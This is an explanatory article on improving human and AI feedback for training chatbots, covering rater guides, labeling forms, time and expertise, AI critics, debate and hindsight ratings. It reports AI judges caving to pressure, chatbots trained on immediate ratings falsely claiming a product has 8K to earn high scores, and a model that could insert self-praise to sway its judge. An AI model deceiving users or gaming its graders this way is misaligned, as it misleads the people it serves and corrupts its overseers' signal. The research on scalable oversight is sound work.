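The usual assumption is that people add up the points. If they judge decisions instead, an algorithm based on this assumption would have to infer from the second choice that coins are bad. An alternative is to assume that people judge by regret, which is how far a path falls short of the best possible play.

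The researchers tried three ways to move people towards one assumption or the other. First, they displayed each path's total or regret beside it. Second, they taught people to calculate these numbers, then had them judge paths in the same game or a new one. Third, they changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for totals or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

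| Change | Target | Did choices fit the target better? | Did the algorithm learn better rewards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers on screen | Total | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Total | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Total | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Total | Slightly | Yes |
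| New question | Regret | Not clearly | Yes |

Displaying the numbers had a clear effect, but a developer can do this only if it already knows the true rewards, and then it doesn't need raters. Training worked in the game where people learned the method, but when they had to apply regret to a new game, their choices didn't move towards it. They also reported more trouble concentrating than people trained on totals, and the researchers suspect fatigue. People in the control groups were already judging largely by regret, which also left less room for improvement. It might be easier to change the algorithm than to change how people judge.

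In one row, training people on totals made their choices fit the assumption much better, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from those choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this is because totals don't always contain enough information to determine the rewards. How well data fits a model can therefore be a misleading measure of its quality.

New wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path ended. Choices moved significantly towards regret, which was not the target.

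The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only 9 or 10. The researchers judged the last column of the table by eye from graphs. They had also taught everyone exactly what each coin and move was worth, so they could tell whether an intervention had changed how people expressed their values or the values themselves. A developer that rewords a question about chatbot answers can't check which of the two it has changed.

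### Changing the form

Some faults are easier to fix by changing the labeling form than by changing the instructions. For example, raters who have no opinion need a way to say so. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers.

Suppose 100 people compare two answers, A and B. Seventy have an opinion, and 80% of them prefer A. The other thirty guess. A gets about 71 votes, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 0.90 between the answers' scores. If the thirty can tick "can't tell" and the developer drops their labels, the gap rises to 1.39, which better reflects the people with an opinion. Now suppose only ten people have an opinion and eight of them prefer A. Dropping the other labels still gives a gap of 1.39, even though 90 people had no opinion. Counting each "can't tell" as half a vote for each answer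 instead gives a gap of 0.12.

Splitting a vote between two answers makes sense when a rater finds them equally good, but not when the rater can't see enough to judge, such as when watching the robot hand from a bad angle. A form should therefore offer "no difference" and "not enough information" as separate options, and a developer should respond to the second by giving the rater more information.

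Developers can spot unreliable labels by repeating items, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a fix for each kind of problem. If a rater contradicts an earlier answer to the same item for no apparent reason, the developer should drop the label or give it less weight. If rewording the question reverses the rater's choice, the developer should revise the question, though the label may still carry a little information. If a rater always picks whichever answer comes first, the developer should fix the form or screen the rater. If raters understand the word "helpful" differently, the developer should clarify the question rather than train a personalised model for each rater, which would treat a misunderstanding as a difference in values.

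The 2020 summarisation project used a simple check for drift in raters' standards. In most batches, the team included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries and tracked how often raters preferred one source to the other. That rate stayed roughly constant. The team also had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, because someone who has already read the post can easily miss that a summary is ambiguous.

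Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe or correct a summary's problems instead of choosing the best summary. A rater who has to choose among four flawed summaries must decide whether a wrong name is worse than a missing fact, and honest raters will disagree. They don't have to agree on which problem is worst to describe or correct the problems. A correction also contains more information. When a rater changes "200 mg" to "20 mg", the developer learns what was wrong, while a choice shows only that the rater preferred another answer. Corrections take longer, though, and raters can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed.

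### From a rater's guide to an AI judge

A language model can also follow written instructions, and it doesn't get tired or need an hourly wage. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with a model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, then used AI feedback instead of human labels to train it to be harmless. DeepSeek, as described earlier, now uses the model being trained to grade answers against written rubrics.

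Some of these instructions come directly from raters' guides. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) adapted its prompt for judging summaries from the 2020 summarisation project. Under its prompt on harm, the AI judge checks, among other things, whether a reply gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". A correct answer about a drug dose might fail that test for sounding too sure. For Reddit answers, the judge has to predict which one readers would upvote, and the prompt includes a reminder that people often upvote what entertains them. Whoever writes such prompts decides whether "better" means careful or popular, and the judge applies that decision to every answer it grades.

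An AI judge may apply a guide more consistently than a crowd of raters, but it doesn't fill the guide's gaps. With the short instructions from 2019, it would have had the same reason as the raters to reward copying. With only Sparrow's specific harm rules, it would have had no rule for the harms in those 19 conversations. DeepSeek's rubrics could have similar gaps.

Wu tested whether AI judges stand by their own choices. Fifteen models from eight companies each judged 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. In one version, the experimenter then calmly thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. For example, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer unhelpful and repetitive but, when told it had preferred that answer, praised it for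 directly addressing the user's request.

In another version, the experimenter described the choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91% across thirteen models. The other two models were left out because a coding error had mixed the two versions.

The match with the 91% for Wu's human participants is a coincidence. The participants weren't told about the swap, while the models were openly pressured and could reread the whole exchange. Wu didn't put people under similar pressure, so the results don't show whether people or models are more easily swayed.

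Wu argues that many models catch false statements by matching them against their own earlier text. When DeepSeek-R1 had given only a letter in the first round, without reasons, its acceptance of false statements rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six caught nearly all the false statements either way. Wu also reports that models gave in more often when their first preference was weak. The study counted a preference as weak whenever the model had disagreed with the human label, however sure the model was, so this result may not show that models give in more often when they are unsure.

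The 91% doesn't measure how often judges err in ordinary grading, because nobody usually argues with the judge during training. When two answers are about equally good, deferring to someone who has a clear view is also defensible. The result matters more if the text under review can put pressure on the judge. For example, a model in training might learn to add a sentence claiming that its answer is clearly the best. Wu didn't test this, but developers who use AI judges should test for it.

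### What a guide can repair

Instructions help most when raters can see everything they need but use it badly. The 2020 project apparently got raters to stop preferring copied Reddit posts, and narrower questions made Sparrow's raters more consistent. Even then, instructions aren't enough if raters lack the time or knowledge to follow them. The crowdworkers had been told to look facts up, but they still missed about four fifths of the factual errors in ordinary chatbot answers.

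Better instructions can't show raters what is hidden behind the robot hand. They can tell raters to be suspicious of what they can't see, but in the example with the silent logs, more suspicion only changed which of two worse methods was preferred. Raters can at least report that they don't know, if the form allows it.

If a rater has no preference between two poems about goldfish, a developer can record the indifference or give the rater a rule, such as preferring the poem that rhymes. The rule would make the labels consistent, but they would reflect the developer's taste.

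A developer could also tell raters to choose hints over full solutions whenever a student asks for help with an exercise. Raters would probably comply, and a model trained on their labels would give more hints. It would give them both to a student who needs to learn the subject and to one who is short of time because of a sick child and three other exams. If the rating form showed what each student had asked for the week before, raters could follow those requests instead. But neither the raters nor the person who wrote the instructions would know how either student did in the exam.

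## Do more time, expertise or AI help improve raters' judgements?

A developer can instruct raters to check an answer, but they may not have the time or knowledge to do it. The developer can pay raters to spend longer, hire specialists, or have an AI model point out possible mistakes. Extra time and specialists cost money, and the AI model also makes mistakes.

### Reading in a hurry

The clearest evidence that more time helps comes from a reading test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Writers produced multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of around 5,000 tokens, and crowdworkers answered them under two conditions. In one, they read the question, skimmed or searched the text for 40 seconds, and had 5 more seconds to answer. In the other, they read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it with no time limit. Accuracy was 48.2% with the time limit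 and 91.2% without it, compared with 25% for guessing.

This gap is larger than it would be for ordinary questions. The writers earned a bonus for each question that most hurried readers got wrong and most unhurried readers got right, which encouraged them to write questions that are hard to answer by skimming. Pang and colleagues also dropped questions that unhurried readers found ambiguous or couldn't agree on. They treated the majority answer among the writer and the unhurried readers as correct, which favours the unhurried readers. This last bias is probably small, because majority votes among new readers with no time limit matched the official answers 93.5% of the time.

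The "hard" half of the dataset exaggerates the effect of time even more. Pang and colleagues called a question hard if at least three of five hurried readers missed it. If all the questions were equally difficult and a hurried reader had a 50% chance of answering each correctly, luck alone would make half of them "hard". The five readers would have scored only 31% on that half, but five new hurried readers would score 50%. The real questions did differ in difficulty, since new readers with no time limit scored 89.1% on the hard half and 97.0% on the rest. But some of the hurried readers' mistakes on the hard half must still have been bad luck.

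Hurried readers' accuracy also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search.

The unhurried readers took 50 to 60 minutes per text, but they read each text once for 20 questions, so each question took only about three minutes. A rater who reads a long document to judge one pair of answers spends all that reading time on a single label. A developer could therefore make careful reading more practical by giving each rater many comparisons about the same document.

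### Would a few more minutes help?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varied only how much time raters had to judge the same AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from other tasks and is mixed.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people questions from QuALITY along with short human-written arguments for two of the answers. In a pilot, accuracy was virtually the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, none of which is long enough to read a QuALITY text. Wen and colleagues also used questions from QuALITY. Their evaluators used the full three minutes, which is still too short to read the text, and accepted many wrong answers.

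In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people doing a decision task without AI were right 58% of the time when they took about 63 seconds and 59% of the time when time pressure cut this to 41 seconds. But *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports that people with enough time were better at judging relevance, trustworthiness and stance.

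One possible explanation for these results is that extra time helps when it lets people do something new, such as read the whole text or look up a fact, but may add nothing if they only keep skimming.

Records of how long raters choose to spend on a pair don't show whether more time improves their judgement, because difficult pairs take longer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, so that raters had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Raters who spent longer reading agreed with one another less, probably because they were unsure, while those who went back to an answer agreed more. Raters returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4%, so some rereading may have been a last check on a decision already made. Raters also tended to skip the later parts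 of answers, where a chatbot may well put warnings.

Fast raters aren't always careless, so a developer who discards the fastest may lose some of the best. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of AI-written stories of about 450 words each. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Leaving out one fast rater, a professional reader, changed the results by 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as leaving out a much slower rater.

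How a developer pays raters may matter more than the time limit it sets. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) found that raters generally needed more time to judge the quality of an answer's information than its presentation, and more time to give low scores than high ones. Low scores took longer partly because raters had to name a specific problem when they gave one, but higher scores were also faster among answers that needed no such explanation. Raters paid a fixed amount per answer can therefore earn more per hour by judging presentation and giving high scores.

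### Fewer labels or better ones

Making 100,000 comparisons takes 5,000 hours at 3 minutes each and 50,000 hours at 30 minutes each. If raters earn $16 an hour, about what Pang and colleagues' unhurried readers earned, the cost rises from $80,000 to $800,000. The table shows how many comparisons raters could make in 5,000 hours at different speeds.

| Time per judgement | Example | Judgements in 5,000 hours |
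| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes | Quick comparison | 100,000 |
| 5.2 minutes | Median for a pair of short stories | about 57,700 |
| 30 minutes | Careful comparison with research | 10,000 |
| 50 minutes | Median for a written code review, described below | 6,000 |

If raters' errors are random, many quick labels are usually more useful than fewer careful ones. On close calls, labels with an error rate of e are worth about (1 − 2e)² as much as error-free labels. Suppose quick raters make random errors 30% of the time and produce 100,000 labels in the time careful raters produce 10,000. The quick labels are then worth about as much as 16,000 error-free ones, so they are more useful than the careful labels even if those contain no errors. The 10,000 careful labels could be worth more only if the quick raters' error rate exceeded about 34%.

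One careful rating is more useful than several quick ones when a quick look misleads most raters. Suppose one of two answers contains a confident falsehood, which only 30% of raters notice in three minutes but 80% notice in 30 minutes. A majority of nine quick raters, who take 27 minutes in total, will pick the better answer only about 10% of the time. A single quick rater will pick it 30% of the time, and a single rater who spends 30 minutes will pick it 80% of the time.

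A developer may also lose little by collecting fewer labels. Under Aouad and colleagues' law, cutting the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers the largest possible gain from training by about 10% if every answer in the data is relevant to new prompts. But Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

There is little direct evidence on this trade-off. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors compared criticisms of computer code. They agreed with each other more often when the code contained a planted bug that someone had described in advance. A model trained to criticise code using only comparisons without planted bugs did much worse, and the researchers suspect that the lower agreement caused this. But the two kinds of data also differed in how much there was to criticise,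 and the results were graded by GPT-4 rather than by people. In the 2020 summarisation project, leaving out the raters who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the reward model.

A developer can compare most pairs quickly and a few carefully. The same 5,000 hours would cover 90,000 quick comparisons and 1,000 careful ones. However, it is hard to know which 1,000 pairs need the extra time.

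### Specialists

A pharmacist may recognise a wrong dose at once, while a crowdworker would have to look it up. But specialists also disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared experts with non-experts at spotting attempts at social influence in text. The table shows agreement at the end of the project, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Self-agreement compares each person's labels before and after the main round of work.

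| | With one another | With themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 0.405 | 0.514 |
| Non-experts | 0.286 | 0.394 |

The experts did better on both measures, but neither of their figures is high. They agreed with themselves only slightly more than with one another, so much of their disagreement may come from wavering rather than lasting differences of opinion. Some people may also have changed their labels because they learned something in the meantime.

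Experts' overall preferences can also be inconsistent with their own detailed scores. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked long AI answers by overall preference and scored them on separate qualities. Some experts' rankings matched their own scores much better than others' did. Experts also agreed with each other less when the systems were close in quality, and substantially more when the researchers considered only three clearly different systems. Low agreement among experts may therefore reflect how hard the comparisons were.

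*JudgmentBench* (2026) compares two ways of assessing legal work, rubrics and preference judgements, and reports a similar main result regardless of the annotators' experience or how long they took. That result is about the difference between the two methods, so experienced annotators may still have been more accurate.

Specialists also need to know the specific subject they are judging. McAleese and colleagues' contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and took about 50 minutes to review each piece of code. They still missed many planted bugs, partly because they sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

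None of these studies had specialists and crowdworkers choose between the same chatbot answers, so they don't show how many bad labels a developer could prevent by using specialists. Hosking and colleagues made a closer comparison, in which the researchers found about five times as many factual errors in ordinary responses as the crowdworkers did. But the researchers also checked more carefully, so time and expertise may both have contributed.

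### Criticism from a model

A model can also point out possible flaws to raters. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, including some with a deliberately hidden flaw. Raters listed as many flaws as they could, with no time limit. Some also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

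With this help, raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it. They also judged the model's summaries more harshly, finding fault with 78% of them rather than 54% and giving an average score of 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when raters had help and 73% when they didn't. But raters with help made more criticisms, and the figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

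The raters in this experiment looked for flaws in answers instead of choosing between them. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help people compare answers, but found that task harder to work with. It is therefore uncertain how much the same help would improve preference labels.

### When a criticism is easier to check than an answer

Saunders and colleagues' approach depends on the idea that people can check a criticism more easily than they can find the flaw themselves. One of their test tasks was to put a list of words in alphabetical order. A reader has to check every neighbouring pair to confirm that a long list is right, but only two words to confirm the criticism that "evolve" should come after "estimate".

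The same applies to an answer about medicines. If a model's criticism is that the answer gives a dose of 200 mg but the official leaflet gives 20 mg, the rater can check the leaflet. A criticism that the advice is "too risky for most patients" takes longer to check, because the rater needs to know about the patients, the alternatives and how much risk is reasonable.

So a criticism helps most when it points to a specific place and the rater has access to the evidence. Some specific criticisms are still hard to check. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a model generated a warning that someone could use symlinks, which are files that redirect to other files, to get around code that restricts file access. A rater who doesn't know about symlinks has to learn about them or accept the criticism without checking it.

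When the model raises no objection, its judgement is even harder to check, because the answer may be correct or the model may have missed a flaw. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could detect some bad answers but not explain what was wrong with them.

### CriticGPT and false alarms

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. For most of the training data, contractors took code written by ChatGPT, hid bugs in it and described each bug. When they then compared criticisms of that code, they already knew at least one bug that a good criticism should mention.

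CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also raised more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its criticisms and edited them wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did, but still more than contractors working without it.

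The researchers then ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters saw no criticism, they gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

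CriticGPT evidently pointed out real problems, but it did not necessarily make raters four times as good at finding them. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, which were probably worse than average. Some raters may also have accepted a criticism because it sounded right.

False alarms matter more when most answers are good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a serious flaw, and a helper objects to 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the good ones. It will raise 80 correct objections and 180 false ones. A rater who accepts them all will mark down more good answers than flawed ones. A rater who can check the objections, and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the false ones, will mark down 72 flawed answers and 18 good ones.

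A helper can also lead raters to make the same mistake, which averaging their judgements doesn't remove. If ten raters see the same false objection, several may accept it. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new, consistent biases that make training worse. They didn't test this by training a chatbot on the assisted labels, because doing so would have been expensive.

Developers can also use a critic to choose which answers to review carefully. When McAleese and colleagues prioritised answers whose criticisms scored highly with their reward model, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented ones. A developer could choose answers for the 1,000 careful comparisons in the earlier example this way.

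### Two models arguing

If a rater can't tell whether a criticism is valid, another model can argue against it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories from the hard half of QuALITY, reduced to two possible answers. The judges never saw the story. Some read a debate in which two models that had seen it defended opposite answers over three rounds. Others read arguments from one model, which defended the wrong answer half the time. A tool marked quotations that really came from the story, and judges were told to trust only those.

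| Help | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also used best-of-N selection to choose the arguments most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard from one adviser, but more accurate when they read a debate. An opponent gives the judge evidence that a single adviser would leave out. Selection also helped the models more when they were defending the right answer.

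Debate is slower than an ordinary rating. People spent more than 1,000 hours on about 6,500 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each. Debate was no more accurate when judges could question the debaters.

Parrish and colleagues had earlier found that opposing arguments did not help judges, although extracts from the story did. Their writers wrote each argument without seeing the opposing one, so nobody rebutted misleading claims. Their judges had only 90 seconds with the text and arguments, and a quarter of those who answered a later survey said they distrusted the arguments. Khan and colleagues used rebuttals, trained judges and automatic checks on quotations, and any of these could explain their better result.

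The checks on quotations may be hard to reproduce when the debate isn't about a story whose text contains the evidence. If the question is whether someone should leave their job, both sides can make plausible predictions, with no text to check them against. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Their debaters also differed from the judges only in having seen the text. The researchers don't know whether debate would work if the models reasoned better than the judges or set out to deceive them.

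### Relying on help too much

Raters can also use an AI assistant to avoid doing the work themselves. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people had five minutes to answer a question about a long text with an AI assistant's help. The instructions warned that the assistant alone would get less than three quarters of the questions right. According to McAleese and colleagues, people and the assistant together did better than either alone. This suggests that people can benefit from an unreliable assistant if they know about its faults.

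However, in the 2026 experiment on critical thinking, people with enough time scored 34.0% at judging trustworthiness if they could use a language model throughout, compared with 44.3% if they couldn't use one. The effect was modest and did not appear for judgements of relevance or stance, and the researchers advise caution. The experiment suggests that access to a capable model can sometimes make people's judgement worse, though it did not measure their ratings of chatbot answers.

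The timing of the help may matter. In the experiments on decisions under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before deciding were faster but over-relied on it more often than people who saw it afterwards. The researchers call their evidence limited, but a developer could still have raters choose first, then show them the AI's criticisms and let them revise their choice. Comparing the two choices would also show how often the AI changes a rater's mind.

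The main experiments on criticism and debate used models from 2022 to 2024. Stronger models may find more flaws and raise fewer false alarms, but may also defend false claims in ways that are harder to check. Developers therefore can't tell from these figures how well current models would help raters.

### What a careful reader still can't know

More time, expertise and AI help can all improve a rater's judgement of an answer's content, but the rater still can't see what will happen to someone who follows the answer.

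Specialists can partly fill this gap because they know how similar cases usually turn out. A doctor may know that a treatment helps seven in ten patients, and an experienced teacher may know that students who copy solutions tend to forget them. But the person asking may be an exception to these general patterns.

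## Can people rate an answer after its consequences are known?

A hindsight rating is one that someone gives after learning an answer's consequences. To get one, a developer could wait a few days and ask the student after her exam. She will then know how she did, while a teacher may know only how students who copy solutions usually do. The developer could instead show a rater a simulated outcome, in which the student copies the solution and then takes the exam. So far, researchers have trained models only on hindsight ratings of simulated outcomes.

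### Forecasts that an answer can inflate

Someone who rates advice as soon as they have read it has to guess how well it will work. They base much of that guess on the advice itself, so an answer can get a better rating by making the likely outcome seem better than it is. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing this incentive by showing raters what happens next before they rate the answer.

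They compare two ways to value an answer. Let z be the person's state of mind after the conversation, including their beliefs, and let s be the facts they will run into, such as whether a television has the resolution they need. U(s, z) is how well things turn out, on average, for a person in state z when the facts are s. U depends on z because people act on their beliefs.

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with each s weighted by how likely the person thinks it is

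hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with each s weighted by how likely a separate world model thinks it is

A world model is an AI model that predicts the consequences of an action. Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so nothing the chatbot writes can affect the model's estimate of the facts.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and one listing doesn't give the resolution. The world model estimates a 20% chance that this television has 8K. Buying a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0.

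| Chatbot's answer | Customer's belief in 8K | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The listing doesn't say | 20% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Yes, it has 8K | 90% | Buys it | +0.8 | −0.6 |

Immediate ratings that follow foresight value favour the false answer, and they would favour a more emphatic falsehood even more. If the chatbot made the customer completely certain, the foresight value would rise to 1, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.6 because the customer buys the same television either way.

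The world model can also be wrong. If it put the chance of 8K at 30%, the false answer would be worth −0.4 and training would still favour the honest answer. At 70%, the false answer would be worth +0.4 and training would favour it instead. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot can't cause such errors, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. A developer still needs a world model that is right about the things that matter.

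Hindsight value doesn't reward honesty for its own sake. If the television has 8K but the customer is hesitating, a chatbot could falsely claim that only one is left in stock. The customer would buy it and be glad, so the lie would get the highest rating.

The rater also has to see enough of the consequences. Suppose each day counts γ times as much as the day before, where γ is below 1. Liang and colleagues show that if the rater sees only the first N days, the comparison between two answers can be off by at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. With a month of hindsight, this limit is about 4% if γ is 0.9 and 73% if γ is 0.99. A month may be long enough to judge a television, but a rater could miss most of what matters about a change of career.

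### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on a chatbot that helps customers choose between three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has the full list, in which some features are marked as unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest. Each customer has one essential requirement, and some also want the lowest price.

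The researchers scored each customer's decision. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable item costs $400 and the customer pays $500 for another, the score is 0.8.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and chose the shop with the better service. In the ordinary version it chose straight after the conversations, while in the hindsight version it first learned whether the items it had bought met the requirement. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

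The table shows how simulated customers fared with Llama-2-7B after reinforcement learning. The ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training labels | Average rating | Average score for the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with outcomes from the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with outcomes from the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A chatbot trained on immediate labels got nearly perfect ratings, but its customers would have done much better to buy nothing. Even a small, less accurate world model raised the score for customer outcomes above zero.

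One conversation shows how the chatbot trained on immediate labels earned its ratings. A customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution wasn't given. The chatbot recommended B as the cheapest one with 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight labels recommended C.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, 100 per version. Each person received a product requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep or return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

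| | Trained on immediate labels | Trained on hindsight labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is unsurprising, because people who have just learned that they bought the wrong television will rate the chatbot lower. It matters more that a developer who had only the immediate ratings in the top row would have judged the two chatbots equally good.

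### How far the result reaches

The study involved 200 people but only ten shopping scenarios. The researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so people in the same scenario who asked the same questions read the same text. In their published significance tests, the researchers counted each person as a separate piece of evidence, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Still, Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight version did consistently better across scenarios. If it did better in all ten, the probability of that happening by luck alone is about 1 in 1,000.

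The training used no human preferences. To check the AI judge, the researchers gave each of ten scenarios to 30 people, and the majority chose the same shop as the judge every time. This result is not conclusive, because a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 20 attempts. The customers' purchases matched the AI's in 95% of cases.

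The hindsight was also limited, because buyers learned only about the item they had bought. In one case, a customer wanted a cheap dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options had them, and Option A cost $950 while Option B cost $770. A chatbot trained on hindsight labels told the customer that only A had them. The customer bought A, for a score of 770/950, or 0.81, and had no way to discover that B had the racks too and was cheaper. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure and warn that their method may still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices. In simulation, they also tried telling the rater about every option, but real buyers seldom find out about the ones they turned down.

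Liang and colleagues got similar results in simulations of restaurant and course recommendations. Some of the honesty also carried over to tasks the chatbot had never trained on. On one set of tests for invented information, Llama-3-8B's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training on hindsight labels, but was 0.43 after training on immediate labels. Sycophancy, measured by how far answers shift with the user's stated preferences, changed less. It fell from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight labels and rose to 0.700 with immediate ones.

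In all these tasks, the researchers set a requirement in advance, and a fact settled whether the customer had met it. Someone asking whether to leave their job has no such preset requirement or deciding fact. The researchers acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect may need more adaptive simulation, and that two people can value the same outcome differently.

A simulated outcome is still a forecast, made by the world model instead of the customer. This is an improvement when the world model can look up the answer in the listing. For the student with the exam, a world model could rely only on how similar students usually do, much as the experienced teacher does.

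### Asking people again

If people rated an answer after a real delay, they could judge it by what happened instead of by a forecast. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE to collect ratings this way, described in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026). It detects when someone talks to a chatbot about a subject such as travel, shopping or homework, and prompts them for a rating after the conversation. It then checks the person's Gmail for a related message, such as a booking confirmation. When one appears, it shows them the old conversation and prompts them to say whether they would now rate it differently.

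Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and the participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. The table shows how many ratings changed.

| Quality | Lowered | Raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 36 | 18 |
| Trust | 32 | 8 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 |

For every quality, most ratings that changed got worse, counting a higher harmfulness rating as worse. Some changes had an obvious cause. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, and a colleague replied that the employer had repealed it. But another participant raised a rating after reading several research papers on the same subject.

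The statistical evidence is much weaker than the table suggests. Only the fall in trust was significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested five qualities. If none had really changed, at least one of five independent tests would still produce a p-value that low about one time in five. For clarity, the p-value was 0.068, although all 29 changes went the same way. The test would give that value if just four people had lowered their ratings, so a few participants may account for most of the changes.

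It's also unclear what caused the changes. Nobody rated a conversation twice without a triggering email, so the study doesn't show whether people changed their ratings because they learned the outcome or because they thought again. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more wary of the chatbot's constant approval. The follow-up question may also have prompted some changes, since asking whether someone would rate an answer differently suggests that they might. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was obvious, could explain some revisions.

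The email was a rough stand-in for an outcome. BITE matched emails to conversations by topic and a minimum overlap in words, and a match doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations, and 44 hours is often too soon to know a grade. BITE shows that people will rate old conversations again. The researchers didn't train a model on the results, so nobody knows whether these second ratings make better labels.

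In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose preference datasets that follow the same people over long periods and record how their preferences change. They want developers to use such data in training, for example by penalising answers that people come to value less, or by rewarding a model when its users keep their skills. They report no dataset or trained model.

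One argument for following people over time is that the same words can mean different things depending on how far apart they are said. Someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring the subject, while someone who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be in trouble. A rater who saw only one of the weekly conversations could miss the pattern.

### Obstacles to waiting

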